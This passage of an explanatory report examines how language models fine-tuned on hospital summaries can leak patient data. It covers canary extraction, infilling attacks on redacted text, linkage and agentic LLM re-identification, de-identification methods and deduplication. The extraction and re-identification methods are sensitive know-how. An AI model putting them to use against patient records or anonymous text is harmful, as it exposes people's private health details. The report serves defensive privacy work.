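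Measures of membership didn't reliably identify the secrets at risk either. Across the runs without differential privacy, one membership test scored 0.54 at predicting which canaries the attack would extract, where guessing would score 0.5. A simple measure based on loss scored 0.69.

With differential privacy at an epsilon of 5, the attacks extracted no canaries from any model, even when a canary appeared 50 times in the training data. The formal guarantee covered only one copy, so it was far weaker for a secret repeated 50 times. The result applies only to these attacks, which made at most ten attempts per canary. It conflicts less with the Munich findings than it first appears to, because a model can guess a common surname but is very unlikely to guess a whole phone number.

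### A penalty for learning individual details

Differential privacy restrains everything a model learns from a record, useful patterns included. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a more selective method, which divides the records into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. While the main model trains on the other half, the method compares the probabilities that the two models give each token:

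advantage = log p(token | main model) − log p(token | reference model)

Both halves of the data contain the usual course of pneumonia, so both models learn it and the advantage stays near zero. A patient's phone number appears in only one half, so the advantage grows as the main model starts to memorize it. Once the advantage passes a set threshold, the method adds a penalty to the loss. It doesn't require anyone to label the sensitive text in advance.

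In the experiment with the 20 random numbers, this method reduced signs of memorization to nearly the level of an untrained model, with almost no loss of predictive performance. On the essays and medical cases, it also balanced memorization and performance better than differential privacy did. But it provides no mathematical guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to it. The released model also learns from only half the records.

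The hospital must divide the summaries by patient. If one patient's twelve summaries are split between the two halves, both models can memorize the same phone number, and the penalty may never apply.

### Answering questions instead of continuing text

In most of these attacks, the attacker gives a model some text and sees how the model continues it. A chatbot user is more likely to ask what medication a named person takes, and the model may answer without reproducing any sentence from the record.

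In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (2026), Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, trained them further to follow instructions, and then tried to extract personal details in several ways. Models that had memorized the text better did not necessarily reveal more in chat. A smaller model could reveal more than a larger one if it was better at processing the information it had learned. Some kinds of detail were also easier to extract than others. A model that rarely reproduces its training text verbatim may therefore still answer questions about the facts in it.

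Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested two kinds of prompt on the same secrets. They added 100 canaries to 5,000 computer-generated patient records, giving each invented patient a medication with a made-up name, such as Mabsartinib. In one test, they gave the model the record up to that name. In the other, they asked which medication the patient had received and supplied its first letter, which made the answer easier. In Qwen3.5-4B, the two measures of leakage had a correlation of 0.84, so they often agreed but were not interchangeable. Both tests measured the probability the model assigned to the correct name, not how often it would give that name.

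An attacker can also use a patient number as the prompt. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attached an invented identifier to each published medical case and trained models to give the diagnosis. They then asked for the diagnosis using only the identifier. The models gave detectably higher probabilities to the diagnoses of patients in their training data. Someone with a hospital letter could try the same query with the patient number printed on it.

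### Which of the hospital's patients are most exposed

Patients with many admissions are at greatest risk, because their details recur most often in the data. If a phone number appears in all twelve of a patient's summaries, the closest case that Noor and colleagues tested is a secret repeated ten times, with three training passes over a collection with a roughly similar number of examples. The extraction rate in that case ranged from 0% to 88% with matched settings and from 69% to 96% with settings tuned for each model. For secrets that appeared once, it ranged from 0% to 0.8% with matched settings and from 0.3% to 30% with tuned settings.

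The hospital's own rates could be lower or higher than these. Noor and colleagues trained the models to fill in a missing private field and then attacked them with the same task, which probably made extraction easier. On the other hand, they updated only a small set of added weights, using a common form of fine-tuning called LoRA that needs less compute. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that LoRA reduced memorization in the essays, so a hospital that updates all the weights could see more leakage.

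Patients with rare conditions are also more exposed, even after a single admission. Their diagnoses are harder to predict from the rest of the summary, so the model is more likely to memorize them, and common cases largely determine when training stops. Training a separate model for a small ward would increase the risk for every patient there, because models memorize more when the dataset is smaller.

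The hospital can reduce these risks somewhat by using the lowest learning rate that gives acceptable performance and stopping when the validation loss stops improving. It should set aside all of a patient's summaries together for validation. Otherwise the model can lower its validation loss by memorizing a patient's phone number from an earlier admission, and training will continue too long.

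## Removing identifiers before training

The most direct protection is to remove identifiers from the text before training. The hospital first has to decide what counts as an identifier. The hardest step is then finding every instance in 100,000 summaries. After that, the hospital has to delete or replace each one and have people check a sample of the result.

### Two routes in US law

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify records. The first, called Safe Harbor, is a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifier, which the hospital must remove for patients and for their relatives, employers and household members. In its guidance on the law, HHS, the US health department, gives the list, which in condensed form covers:

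- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people share them
- all parts of a date except the year, and exact ages over 89
- phone and fax numbers, and email, web and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device numbers, fingerprints and other biometrics, and full-face photographs
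- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The last item is broad enough to include a job title such as president of the state university. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone. HHS illustrates such knowledge with a multiple birth so unusual that newspapers reported it. Merely knowing about research on re-identification does not count as actual knowledge, so a hospital can meet the Safe Harbor standard even if it knows that language models can identify people from such text.

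Under the second route, expert determination, a person with suitable statistical expertise judges and documents that the expected recipients have only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone. HHS sets no numerical threshold because the risk depends on what else those recipients can find out. Some experts put a time limit on their judgement because technology and available data change, but a limit offers little protection once the hospital has published the model's weights.

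Once the hospital has met either standard, HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with the text, although HHS acknowledges that some risk remains. Custodians' own agreements may define de-identified data differently. Safe Harbor lets the hospital leave its doctors' names in the text. Those names recur often enough for a model to memorize them easily, and they can reveal which department treated a patient.

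### Finding the identifiers

The simplest detectors use rules, such as a search for ten digits formatted like a phone number. Others are models trained on notes with hand-labelled identifiers, and they can use context to tell whether "May" is a month or a patient's name. A hospital can also instruct a general-purpose language model to return each note with the identifiers replaced. Two measures of a detector's performance are recall, the share of real identifiers it finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real identifiers.

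Palacios, Neeley and colleagues compared these approaches in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), using 100 notes from the children's cancer service of a Texas hospital. (PHI, or protected health information, is HIPAA's term for identifiable health data.) Rules alone found 57.4% of the identifiers, two purpose-built systems found 76% and 80%, and the four best language models found between 93% and 98%. The model that found the most also removed over 2,000 pieces of text that the human labellers had not marked. One of the purpose-built systems, Stanford's TiDE, was at a disadvantage because it did not have the list of each patient's real details that it normally receives. On a second set of notes from the same hospital, TiDE found about 97% of identifiers with or without that list.

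A detector trained on a hospital's own notes can find identifiers as well as human annotators. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 4,470 labelled notes from a hospital in Antwerp. On 300 other notes from that hospital, the model found 98.9% of the identifying text, while two human annotators found 98.8% and 98.5%. Three general-purpose detectors found 49% to 77%.

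The same model found only 87.0% of identifiers in notes from a family practice. Recall at another institution is therefore a poor guide to recall on the hypothetical hospital's summaries, so the hospital needs to label a sample of its own to measure it.

A detector with high average recall can also miss many identifiers in one category. In *SHIELD* (2026), a test on 1,381 clinical notes, the best language models averaged 90% recall across categories but never exceeded 66% on locations. Combining detectors helps, because one may catch what another misses. Burkin (*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, 2026) reached 95.3% recall on discharge summaries by combining rules, a clinical name detector and a language model that runs on the hospital's own computers.

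Running a language model locally keeps the records on site but can be slow. On the same graphics card, the small Antwerp model processed 300 notes in 18 seconds, while a local language model took over three hours. At those speeds, 100,000 summaries of similar length would take the Antwerp model under two hours and the language model about six weeks.

### What 99% recall leaves behind

If each summary contains 20 identifiers, the hospital has 2 million to remove. Even a very good detector leaves many of them in the text:

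| Recall | Identifiers left | Summaries with at least one | Chance that a patient with twelve summaries has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100,000 | 64% | over 99% |
| 99% | 20,000 | 18% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 2,000 | 2% | 21% |

Twenty identifiers per summary is plausible, since the Antwerp hospital notes averaged 14 and the Texas notes 53. Most of the missed identifiers would probably be dates, which made up 72% of the labelled identifiers in Texas, while names made up 22%. With that mix, and if the detector missed every kind equally often, 20,000 missed identifiers would include about 4,500 names of patients, relatives and staff.

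Only a small share of these would surface in the model's output, since a detail that appears once is hard to extract. But the last two columns of the table assume that misses occur at random, and in practice they cluster. A detector that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it in every summary. Clustering reduces the number of patients affected, but it leaves the same names in the data many times. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) confirms that repeated identifiers leak most.

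### Identifiers missing from the answer key

Researchers calculate a detector's recall by comparing its output with notes that people have labelled, so an identifier that the labellers overlooked does not count as a miss. Palacios and colleagues found such oversights when their language models removed 414 pieces of text that the labels did not mark as identifiers. An expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all 49 were identifiers.

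Many were local terms, such as the hospital's abbreviation, the names of its buildings and codes for its operating rooms. The team then relabelled the ten notes with the largest discrepancies, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those ten notes, one language model's recall with standard instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. When the instructions also named the kinds of local term to look for, recall rose to 98.0%.

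The researchers chose the ten worst cases, so the fall is not typical of all 100 notes. The improvement may also be smaller in other collections, because they wrote the new instructions after studying errors in this one. Still, given this result, a custodian has reason to ask who labelled the notes used to measure a vendor's recall, and whether those people knew the local terms.

If a hospital publishes a model under its own name, that name reveals little when it appears in the model's output. A building's name can reveal much more, for example if the building houses only the psychiatric ward. The hospital should therefore list its buildings, wards, clinics and internal codes before it runs any detector.

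### Labels and realistic substitutes

The simplest replacement for an identifier is a label such as NAME or DATE. Labels leave the text readable, but a model trained on that text learns to write labels. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) masked a set of medical conversations with Presidio, a free detection tool from Microsoft, and then fine-tuned a model on them. In 36% of the replies that called for a personal detail, the model wrote a label instead. Presidio had also missed nearly half of the locations and mistaken some medication quantities for dates of birth.

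Labels also make any name that the software misses easy to spot. Many hospitals therefore use realistic substitutes, so that a reader cannot tell a missed name from the invented ones. This method is called "hiding in plain sight". *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes one such procedure, in which software replaces detected names and addresses with invented ones and staff then check the results.

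How well this works depends on how the software chooses the substitutes. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient called Sandy whose name appears repeatedly in a note. If the software always writes Sara, one missed Sandy stands out. The paper's method instead repeats the previous substitute half the time and otherwise picks a new one, giving a sequence such as Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria, in which a single missed Sandy looks like another substitute.

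They counted a document as leaking if a real identifier still appeared in it more times than any substitute. In simulations with a detector that misses 0.1% of identifiers, the share of leaking documents fell from 27.1% with one consistent substitute to 0.1% with the new method. This measures whether a reader could pick out the real identifier by counting, not what a model learns from the text. The researchers did not test attackers who use language models.

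If a model is trained on such text and the detector missed the name Sandy in all twelve of a patient's summaries while the substitutes kept changing, the real name may appear next to that patient's history more often than any substitute. Someone who knows Sandy can also put the real name in a prompt, and the invented names then offer no protection. A casual user may not be able to tell real names from invented ones, because the model may write both with equal confidence. Some invented names will also belong to real people, who could then appear to have illnesses they never had.

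Dates need separate treatment because doctors and researchers care about the time between events. Hellemans and colleagues shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so a follow-up six weeks after surgery still appears six weeks later. Anyone who knows one real date and can match it to the record can work out the rest. Hellemans and colleagues cite an outside audit at the University of California, San Francisco, which has de-identified more than 130 million notes. The auditors found no remaining identifiers in the 17 categories other than dates, and estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk. At that rate, fewer than 15 of the hospital's 60,000 patients would be at risk.

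### Checking a sample by hand

Realistic substitutes can fool the hospital's own checkers as well as outsiders, so the checkers should see which words the software has replaced and look for missed names among the rest. The hospital also needs to keep a secure copy of the originals so that it can tell later whether a name in the model's output is real.

Finding no identifiers in a sample is only modest evidence that the whole collection is free of them. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* reports a check of 400 de-identified Japanese records that found no direct identifiers, but describes it as a sanity check. By the rule of three, a random sample of 400 clean notes is still compatible with identifiers in 0.75% of the collection, or 750 of the hospital's summaries. This estimate also assumes that the checkers notice every identifier, and the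 two annotators in Antwerp each missed more than 1% of the identifying text. Having two people read each sampled note independently would catch more.

### Passwords and keys in public datasets

Passwords and access keys should be easier to find than names, since many have a distinctive format and software can test whether they work. Yet a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and training data, found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*).

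Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But the count is fairly convincing because it includes only credentials that still worked. Many of the database logins seemed to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, but other credentials could let someone change software that many people install.

The scan did not test whether any model reproduces these credentials, but one case shows how a secret can be copied many times before training. Someone pasted code containing a cloud access key into a chatbot, a public collection of chats included the conversation, and about 18 copies of that conversation ended up on Hugging Face. Anyone holding private messages or support logs should run a credential scanner as well as a name detector, and cancel any keys the scanner finds. Unlike a diagnosis, a key can be cancelled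 so that later disclosure does no harm.

### Training on the original and publishing a redacted copy

The hospital might train on the original summaries, to avoid labels and detection errors, and give researchers only a redacted copy. Anyone with both the copy and the model can then try to recover what was redacted. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) defined this attack, in which the attacker has a sentence with a name masked and queries the model to work out which name belongs there.

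Diffusion language models are well suited to it. An ordinary model writes from left to right, whereas a diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. A redacted document already has this form. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two such models on 10,000 Enron emails, with five passes over the data. They then masked the email addresses or phone numbers in passages from those emails and had the models restore them. The table shows how many they restored exactly:

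| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B before fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| LLaDA-8B after fine-tuning | 40.5% | 28.9% |
| Dream-7B before fine-tuning | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Dream-7B after fine-tuning | 10.8% | 35.8% |

Some of the email addresses may be guesses based on the names still visible in the surrounding text, so the phone numbers are better evidence of memorization.

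Ordinary models are vulnerable too. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the same emails, restored 35.9% of the addresses using only the text before each gap. It restored about 50%, more than either diffusion model, when the researchers generated 16 candidates for each gap and chose the one that best fitted the text on both sides.

Furukawa and Oprea found lower but still substantial rates with invented personal details, which no model could have seen in pretraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical conversations, stopping when the validation loss was lowest. An attacker with a person's name and redacted record could then find the right email address within 50 guesses about 20% of the time, and the right city about 23% of the time. Dates of birth were found much less often, about 2.5% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the rates for email addresses and cities were about 9% and 8%.

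The hospital can prevent this by training only on the redacted text. It should also check whether it has previously shared a de-identified version of the same records, because a model trained on the originals could help past recipients restore what the hospital removed.

### What the model can still repeat

If the hospital removes every copy of a patient's phone number, the model cannot have memorized it from the summaries and could produce it only by chance or from its pretraining data. Removing names and exact appointment dates also blocks attacks that start from them. Neither protection covers identifiers that the detector misses.

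A model can still memorize everything else in the summary, including the diagnosis, medication, family circumstances and the doctor's account of what happened. Osborne and colleagues' software cannot replace phrases such as "governor's wife" or the details of an unusual accident, so a person has to find and remove them. A model could therefore repeat a summary without names almost word for word, and someone who recognised the patient from the accident would learn the rest of the medical history.

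## Re-identifying people from what remains

Linkage means matching a record without a name to a source that has one. A reader who recognises a patient from an unusual accident has done a simple form of it. Linkage uses quasi-identifiers, so it can work even when every name and phone number has been removed.

### How linkage works

An attacker looks for a combination of details that only one record in the data has, then looks for the same combination alongside a name in another source. Finally, the attacker judges whether anyone else in the population shares that combination, because if so, the match may be wrong.

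Suppose the hospital gives researchers de-identified summaries for a random 6,000 of its 60,000 patients. One researcher has a neighbour who had a hip replacement at the hospital in 2024, and also knows the neighbour's birthday. With invented numbers, the search might go like this:

| What the researcher knows | Patients at the hospital who fit | Patients in the sample who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, hip replacement in 2024 | 240 | 24 |
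| Also born in 1950 | 12 | 1 |
| Also born in May 1950 | 1 | 1 |

The birth year narrows the sample to one record, but that record has only a 1 in 12 chance of being the neighbour's, since the sample could have included any of the 12 women. Only the neighbour also matches the birth month, so the record is hers, provided its dates are right.

If the researcher already knows that the neighbour is in the sample, the birth year is enough to identify the neighbour's record, because no other record in the sample fits. Membership inference can therefore help an attacker even when membership itself reveals nothing sensitive.

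In the best-known real case, in the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of the governor of Massachusetts in insurance data on 135,000 patients. The data had no names or addresses, but it included each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit postcode. She matched these to the local voter list, which contained the same details and cost $20 (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011, *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*).

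### How few details it takes

Sweeney later estimated that birth date, sex and five-digit postcode were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%.

A rough calculation shows why the share is so high. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 58,400 combinations (80 × 365 × 2). If a postcode area has n residents spread evenly over these combinations, the chance that a particular resident's combination is unique is about e^(−n/58,400). That is 84% in an area of 10,000 people and 60% in an area of 30,000. HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule reduces the birth date to a year and the postcode to an area of more than 20,000 people. That leaves 160 combinations of birth year and sex, each shared by an average of at least 125 people.

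Safe Harbor therefore works well against an attacker who has only a voter list. But medical records contain much more than age, sex and area, and other kinds of detail can be just as distinctive. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied film ratings from about half a million Netflix subscribers, which Netflix had published without names. Knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, was enough to single out that subscriber's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the eight were wrong.

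De Montjoye and others (2013) found something similar in mobile phone data on 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving an hour and the nearest phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them. A patient with a dozen admissions leaves a comparable trail. Date shifting doesn't hide it, because the gaps between admissions stay the same. A relative who remembers several of the dates could look for the same gaps in the shifted records.

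Custodians sometimes release only a sample, reasoning that an attacker can't be sure a match is the right person. Rocher and others (2019) used a statistical model to estimate how often such matches would be correct. They calculated that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, however incomplete. In the hip-replacement example, sampling protected the neighbour only until the researcher used the birth month.

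Even when someone's record is unique in a dataset, an attacker needs a source with names to identify them. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with about 50 public profiles on the film site IMDb and found two matches.

### The case that the risk is small

El Emam and colleagues searched for all attacks published up to October 2010 that had re-identified real people, and found 14. On average, the attacks identified 26% of the records, and 34% for health data. These averages are very uncertain because many of the attacks were on small datasets. In one such attack, an expert witness identified 18 of 20 people in an Illinois cancer registry from the type of cancer, the postcode and the date of diagnosis.

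In 12 of the 14 attacks, the custodian had not de-identified the data to a recognised standard. The Massachusetts data would have failed Safe Harbor because it included postcodes and birth dates, and the Illinois data because it included postcodes. Only one attack was on health data that met the standard. HHS commissioned it as a test, and it correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people (0.013%). At that rate, 8 of the hospital's 60,000 patients would be identifiable.

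El Emam and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show that proper de-identification fails, but they had only one test on health data, which is too little to show that it works. They also point out that published attacks may be unrepresentative, because researchers rarely publish failures and malicious attackers have good reason to hide their successes. All of them worked as consultants on de-identification. In a *Correction* to the paper, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) added that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics.

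None of the health attacks in the review involved clinical text. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, make the case that the risk there is also very low if the text stays in a secure data environment. They express it as a product:

risk = P(an identifier slips through) × P(the attacker recognises it as real) × P(the attacker gets access to the text)

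Ford and colleagues put the combined probability of re-identification close to zero, because the best detectors miss only 1% to 3% of identifiers, realistic substitutes for the detected ones hide most of those missed, and vetting keeps most attackers out. They know of no UK patient who has been re-identified from shared health data, and no reports of re-identification from MIMIC, a collection of American hospital records that has been widely available for years.

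But the formula covers only missed identifiers, and Ford and colleagues acknowledge that unique events can also re-identify people. Their examples are living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, and leaving prison on a particular date. Such details are more common in free text than in coded data, and harder to assess because a person or a program has to read each document to find them.

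Ford and colleagues describe a study that looked for details of this kind in a year's discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals. Many of the details, such as a divorce or the ages of a patient's children, would not identify anyone on their own, but having several records from the same patient increased the risk of identification. Members of the public who discussed the findings thought researchers should see details like the children's ages only if the research required them.

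The argument for low risk also depends heavily on the secure environment. If the hospital publishes a model's weights, the last factor in the formula no longer protects text the model has memorized.

### The Guardian's test of UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers and shares it with approved researchers after removing names and other direct identifiers. Some researchers accidentally posted parts of the data online, including a file of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. In March 2026 the Guardian newspaper, with one volunteer's consent, found that person in the data using their month and year of birth and details of a major operation, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

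UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had given the newspaper the information it needed. He also wrote that after 14 years of sharing data, UK Biobank had no evidence that anyone had been identified unwillingly.

In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, an editorial on the leaks, Rocher and Morley respond that the test relied on two easily known facts. They add that, under the UK regulator's guidance, data with names removed still counts as personal if someone could identify people in it using public resources and ordinary investigative techniques.

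The newspaper's result and UK Biobank's statement can both be true. UK Biobank can only report the cases it hears about, and someone who finds a colleague's diagnosis in a leaked file is unlikely to tell UK Biobank. The Guardian showed that a match was possible for one volunteer, but not how many people have tried or how many of the 400,000 could be found in the same way. Still, the volunteer's cooperation matters less than Collins suggests, because relatives, friends and colleagues often know when someone was born and what operation they had, and can look for a match without anyone's permission.

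The test doesn't contradict the low rate in the HHS study either, because Safe Harbor would have removed the birth month and exact diagnosis dates. That American rule doesn't apply to UK Biobank.

UK Biobank's position has since become more cautious. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), published in June after people in China had offered participants' data for sale, repeats that UK Biobank knows of no participant identified without their cooperation. But the report also finds a lack of "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the risk and calls for a forensic statistical analysis that considers rare diseases, remote postcodes, social media and the latest AI models. A letter at the front of the report gives free text in clinical notes as an example of indirectly identifying information, which UK Biobank does not supply to researchers. The hypothetical hospital would train its model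 on this kind of text.

### What language models have changed

Linking free text to an individual used to require someone to read each document, pick out the telling details and search for them. Ford and colleagues thought this limited the danger, since an attacker could pursue only one patient at a time. Language models can now do the reading and searching cheaply.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, demonstrated re-identification on Anthropic's 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists. In 24 of them, the scientist mentioned published work. A model with web search matched six of the 24 to specific publications, taking about four minutes and costing less than 50 cents per interview. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identified the scientist, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the possibilities. Li checked the matches by hand,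 but no participant confirmed them.

Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The hospital couldn't give that answer, because its patients would be relying on the redaction.

In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed the direct identifiers and asked a model with web search to identify the user. The model named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for most of the rest.

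They also compared language models with an older matching method adapted from the Netflix attack. When they set both methods so that 99% of the proposed matches were right, the language models linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and the older method linked 0.1%. People who link their own accounts are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. On a harder task, matching users across film forums on Reddit, the language models matched 2.8% and the older method matched 0%.

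Re-identification is difficult to measure on real anonymous text because nobody has a list of the true identities. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, avoided this problem by generating 822 fictional interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. They removed the names and tested models in 15 configurations. The best five each identified between 47% and 48% of the people, and two of those five used open-weight models.

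Even without web search, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training. A model's confidence rating was also often a good guide to whether its answer was right. Wen and Li found that, for the six strongest configurations with search, 89% to 97% of the answers marked as high-confidence were correct. An attacker can thus run a model on thousands of records and follow up only the high-confidence answers.

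### Where the models fail

The people in Wen and Li's test all had public web pages about their work, so the 47% can't be applied to the general population. Wen and Li also tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's collection, who included office workers and artists as well as the scientists. They found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4%.

Re-identifying people from court decisions was harder still. In *Anonymity at Risk*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) used several models to try to name people in 7,673 anonymized rulings of Switzerland's highest court. The court checked the plausible answers and found that the models had correctly named one person. But when the researchers removed the names from Wikipedia biographies, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got at least part of the name right in 71% of cases, with five guesses each.

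In a smaller test, the researchers started with seven rulings that they had already traced to named people by hand through newspaper reports. They let GPT-4 search a collection of those reports and 1,000 unrelated articles, and it identified five of the seven people, although it gave only one full name. It had to combine details from several articles because no single one was enough. The rulings had seemed safe largely because the models lacked the right articles.

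These 2023 models had no web access, so their low rate on rulings is weak evidence of what current models could do. Wen and Li's results suggest that access to the right source matters most. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the models they tested gave the right answer 91% of the time.

Most patients probably have no public account of their admission, which protects them from being identified by a stranger searching online. The exceptions include anyone whose accident made the local news or who wrote about their illness online. A neighbour who already knows about a patient's operation could identify them without a public source.

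### Rewriting the text

If ordinary phrases identify people, a custodian can rewrite them. Wen and Li tested several ways of doing this on 143 of their interviews, each of which at least one model had identified. On the original text, the models succeeded 75% of the time on average. Masking names, places and organisations with Presidio lowered this only to 62%, and then paraphrasing the masked text lowered it to 46%.

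Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones had the largest effect of any change to the text, lowering the average to 34% while altering less than 1% of the characters. Some models detected that the false facts contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and identified the person anyway. This method would also be a poor choice for a clinical model, which could learn incorrect medical information from the altered histories.

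Wen and Li also told the models not to identify anyone, which reduced the average success rate to 22%. But an attacker with an open-weight model can leave that instruction out.

Li, Wen and Li (2026) developed a more careful method, AURA, in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. A model with web search first looks for details that could identify the speaker. AURA then masks the passages that reveal those details, writes several possible replacements and keeps the version that gives away least. If versions tie, it keeps the one that loses the least useful content. For example, it might replace a job at a named laboratory with a job in a research group.

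They tested it on 53 real interviews from Anthropic's collection that they had already managed to trace. To measure usefulness, they checked how much of the information linking a speaker's background to their views and habits survived the rewriting. The ranges for identification cover three attacking models:

| Method | Interviews still identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
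| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Earlier method with repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Word replacement with differential privacy, epsilon 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Word replacement with differential privacy, epsilon 140 | 4–10 | 59% |

AURA gives the best balance here, but it loses about a quarter of the measured information and has no mathematical guarantee. It protected these interviews against three models, and a later model with better search might find more. The last two rows cover a technique that randomly replaces words in each document, so they don't show how well differential privacy works when a developer applies it to training.

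Nobody has shown that rewriting works as well on discharge summaries. An interview about work habits may lose little when "a marine biologist in Bergen" becomes "a scientist in Europe", but the unusual details in a medical record are often the clinically important ones. The hospital could safely change "fell from the church tower while repairing the bell" to "fell from a height", but making a rare diagnosis equally vague would remove what a doctor would want the model to learn.

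AURA's first step also creates a problem for hospitals, because a model that searches the web for identifying details may send those details to an outside company, even though the rewriting can run on local computers. A hospital would have to find the details another way, such as by asking staff to review a sample for local news stories and unusual family circumstances.

### When a model reproduces a nameless record

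If the hospital's model reproduces a de-identified summary from its training data, a reader can link the summary to a person just as if the hospital had shared the file. The researcher who knows a neighbour's birth month and the year of their hip replacement needs only a model that has memorized the rest.

UK Biobank's committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on its participants' records to reproduce those records, and wants the analysis of re-identification risk to include this possibility.

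A record in a model's output is more doubtful than one in a file, since the model may have invented it or mixed several patients together. A match on several unusual details would remove much of that doubt, but a match on common ones could attach an invented illness to a real person. Language models that do the matching make the same kind of mistake. In Wen and Li's tests, when a model had the right name in its search results but didn't choose it, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

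The hospital can make linkage harder by reducing dates to years where the timing of events doesn't matter, and by cutting family and social details the model doesn't need. Patients with many admissions need particular attention, because their summaries together contain more clues. The hospital can honestly tell patients that it has removed their names and reduced identifying details, but it can't promise that a relative or colleague who read their summary wouldn't recognise them.

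## Removing duplicates before training

De-identification leaves most of each discharge summary in place, and much of the remaining text appears more than once in the collection. Models reproduce repeated text far more readily than text they have seen once, so developers commonly remove repeated documents and passages before training, a step called deduplication. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building training collections, distinguishes exact copies of a document, documents that differ only in a header or footer, and mostly original documents that share long stretches of standard wording. No single algorithm finds all of these, so developers often combine two.

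### Finding repeated passages

Comparing every passage in a large collection with every other would take far too long. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) avoided this with a suffix array, a sorted index of the whole text.

A program first joins all the documents into one long sequence. It then takes the text from each position to the end of the sequence and sorts these stretches alphabetically. For the word "banana", the index looks like this:

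| Starts at letter | Text from there to the end | Beginning shared with the line above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | |
| 4 | ana | a |
| 2 | anana | ana |
| 1 | banana | none |
| 5 | na | none |
| 3 | nana | na |

Sorting brings repeated passages together, so the program only has to compare each line with the one above it. Here the longest match is "ana", which starts at letters 2 and 4.

Lee and colleagues counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, and deleted the matching passage from one of the two documents. They had found no accidental matches among the 25-token examples they checked, and doubled the length to be safe. Processing 4 gigabytes of Wikipedia text took 2.3 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores. The hospital's 0.6 gigabytes would be a small job even on an ordinary server.

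### Finding similar documents

Exact matching misses documents that differ by a word here and there. For these, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, a method from 1997 that estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them in full. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences. They used sequences of five words, but three are enough for an example:

- patient fell at home and broke left hip
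- patient fell at home and broke right hip

Each sentence contains six three-word sequences. Four occur in both sentences, and there are eight different sequences altogether, so the similarity (known as the Jaccard index) is 4/8, or 0.5.

To estimate this figure, the program gives every sequence a fixed but random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. Each of the eight sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. If one of the four shared sequences has it, both documents keep the same number; otherwise, they keep different numbers. So the chance that the two numbers match is 4/8, which equals the similarity.

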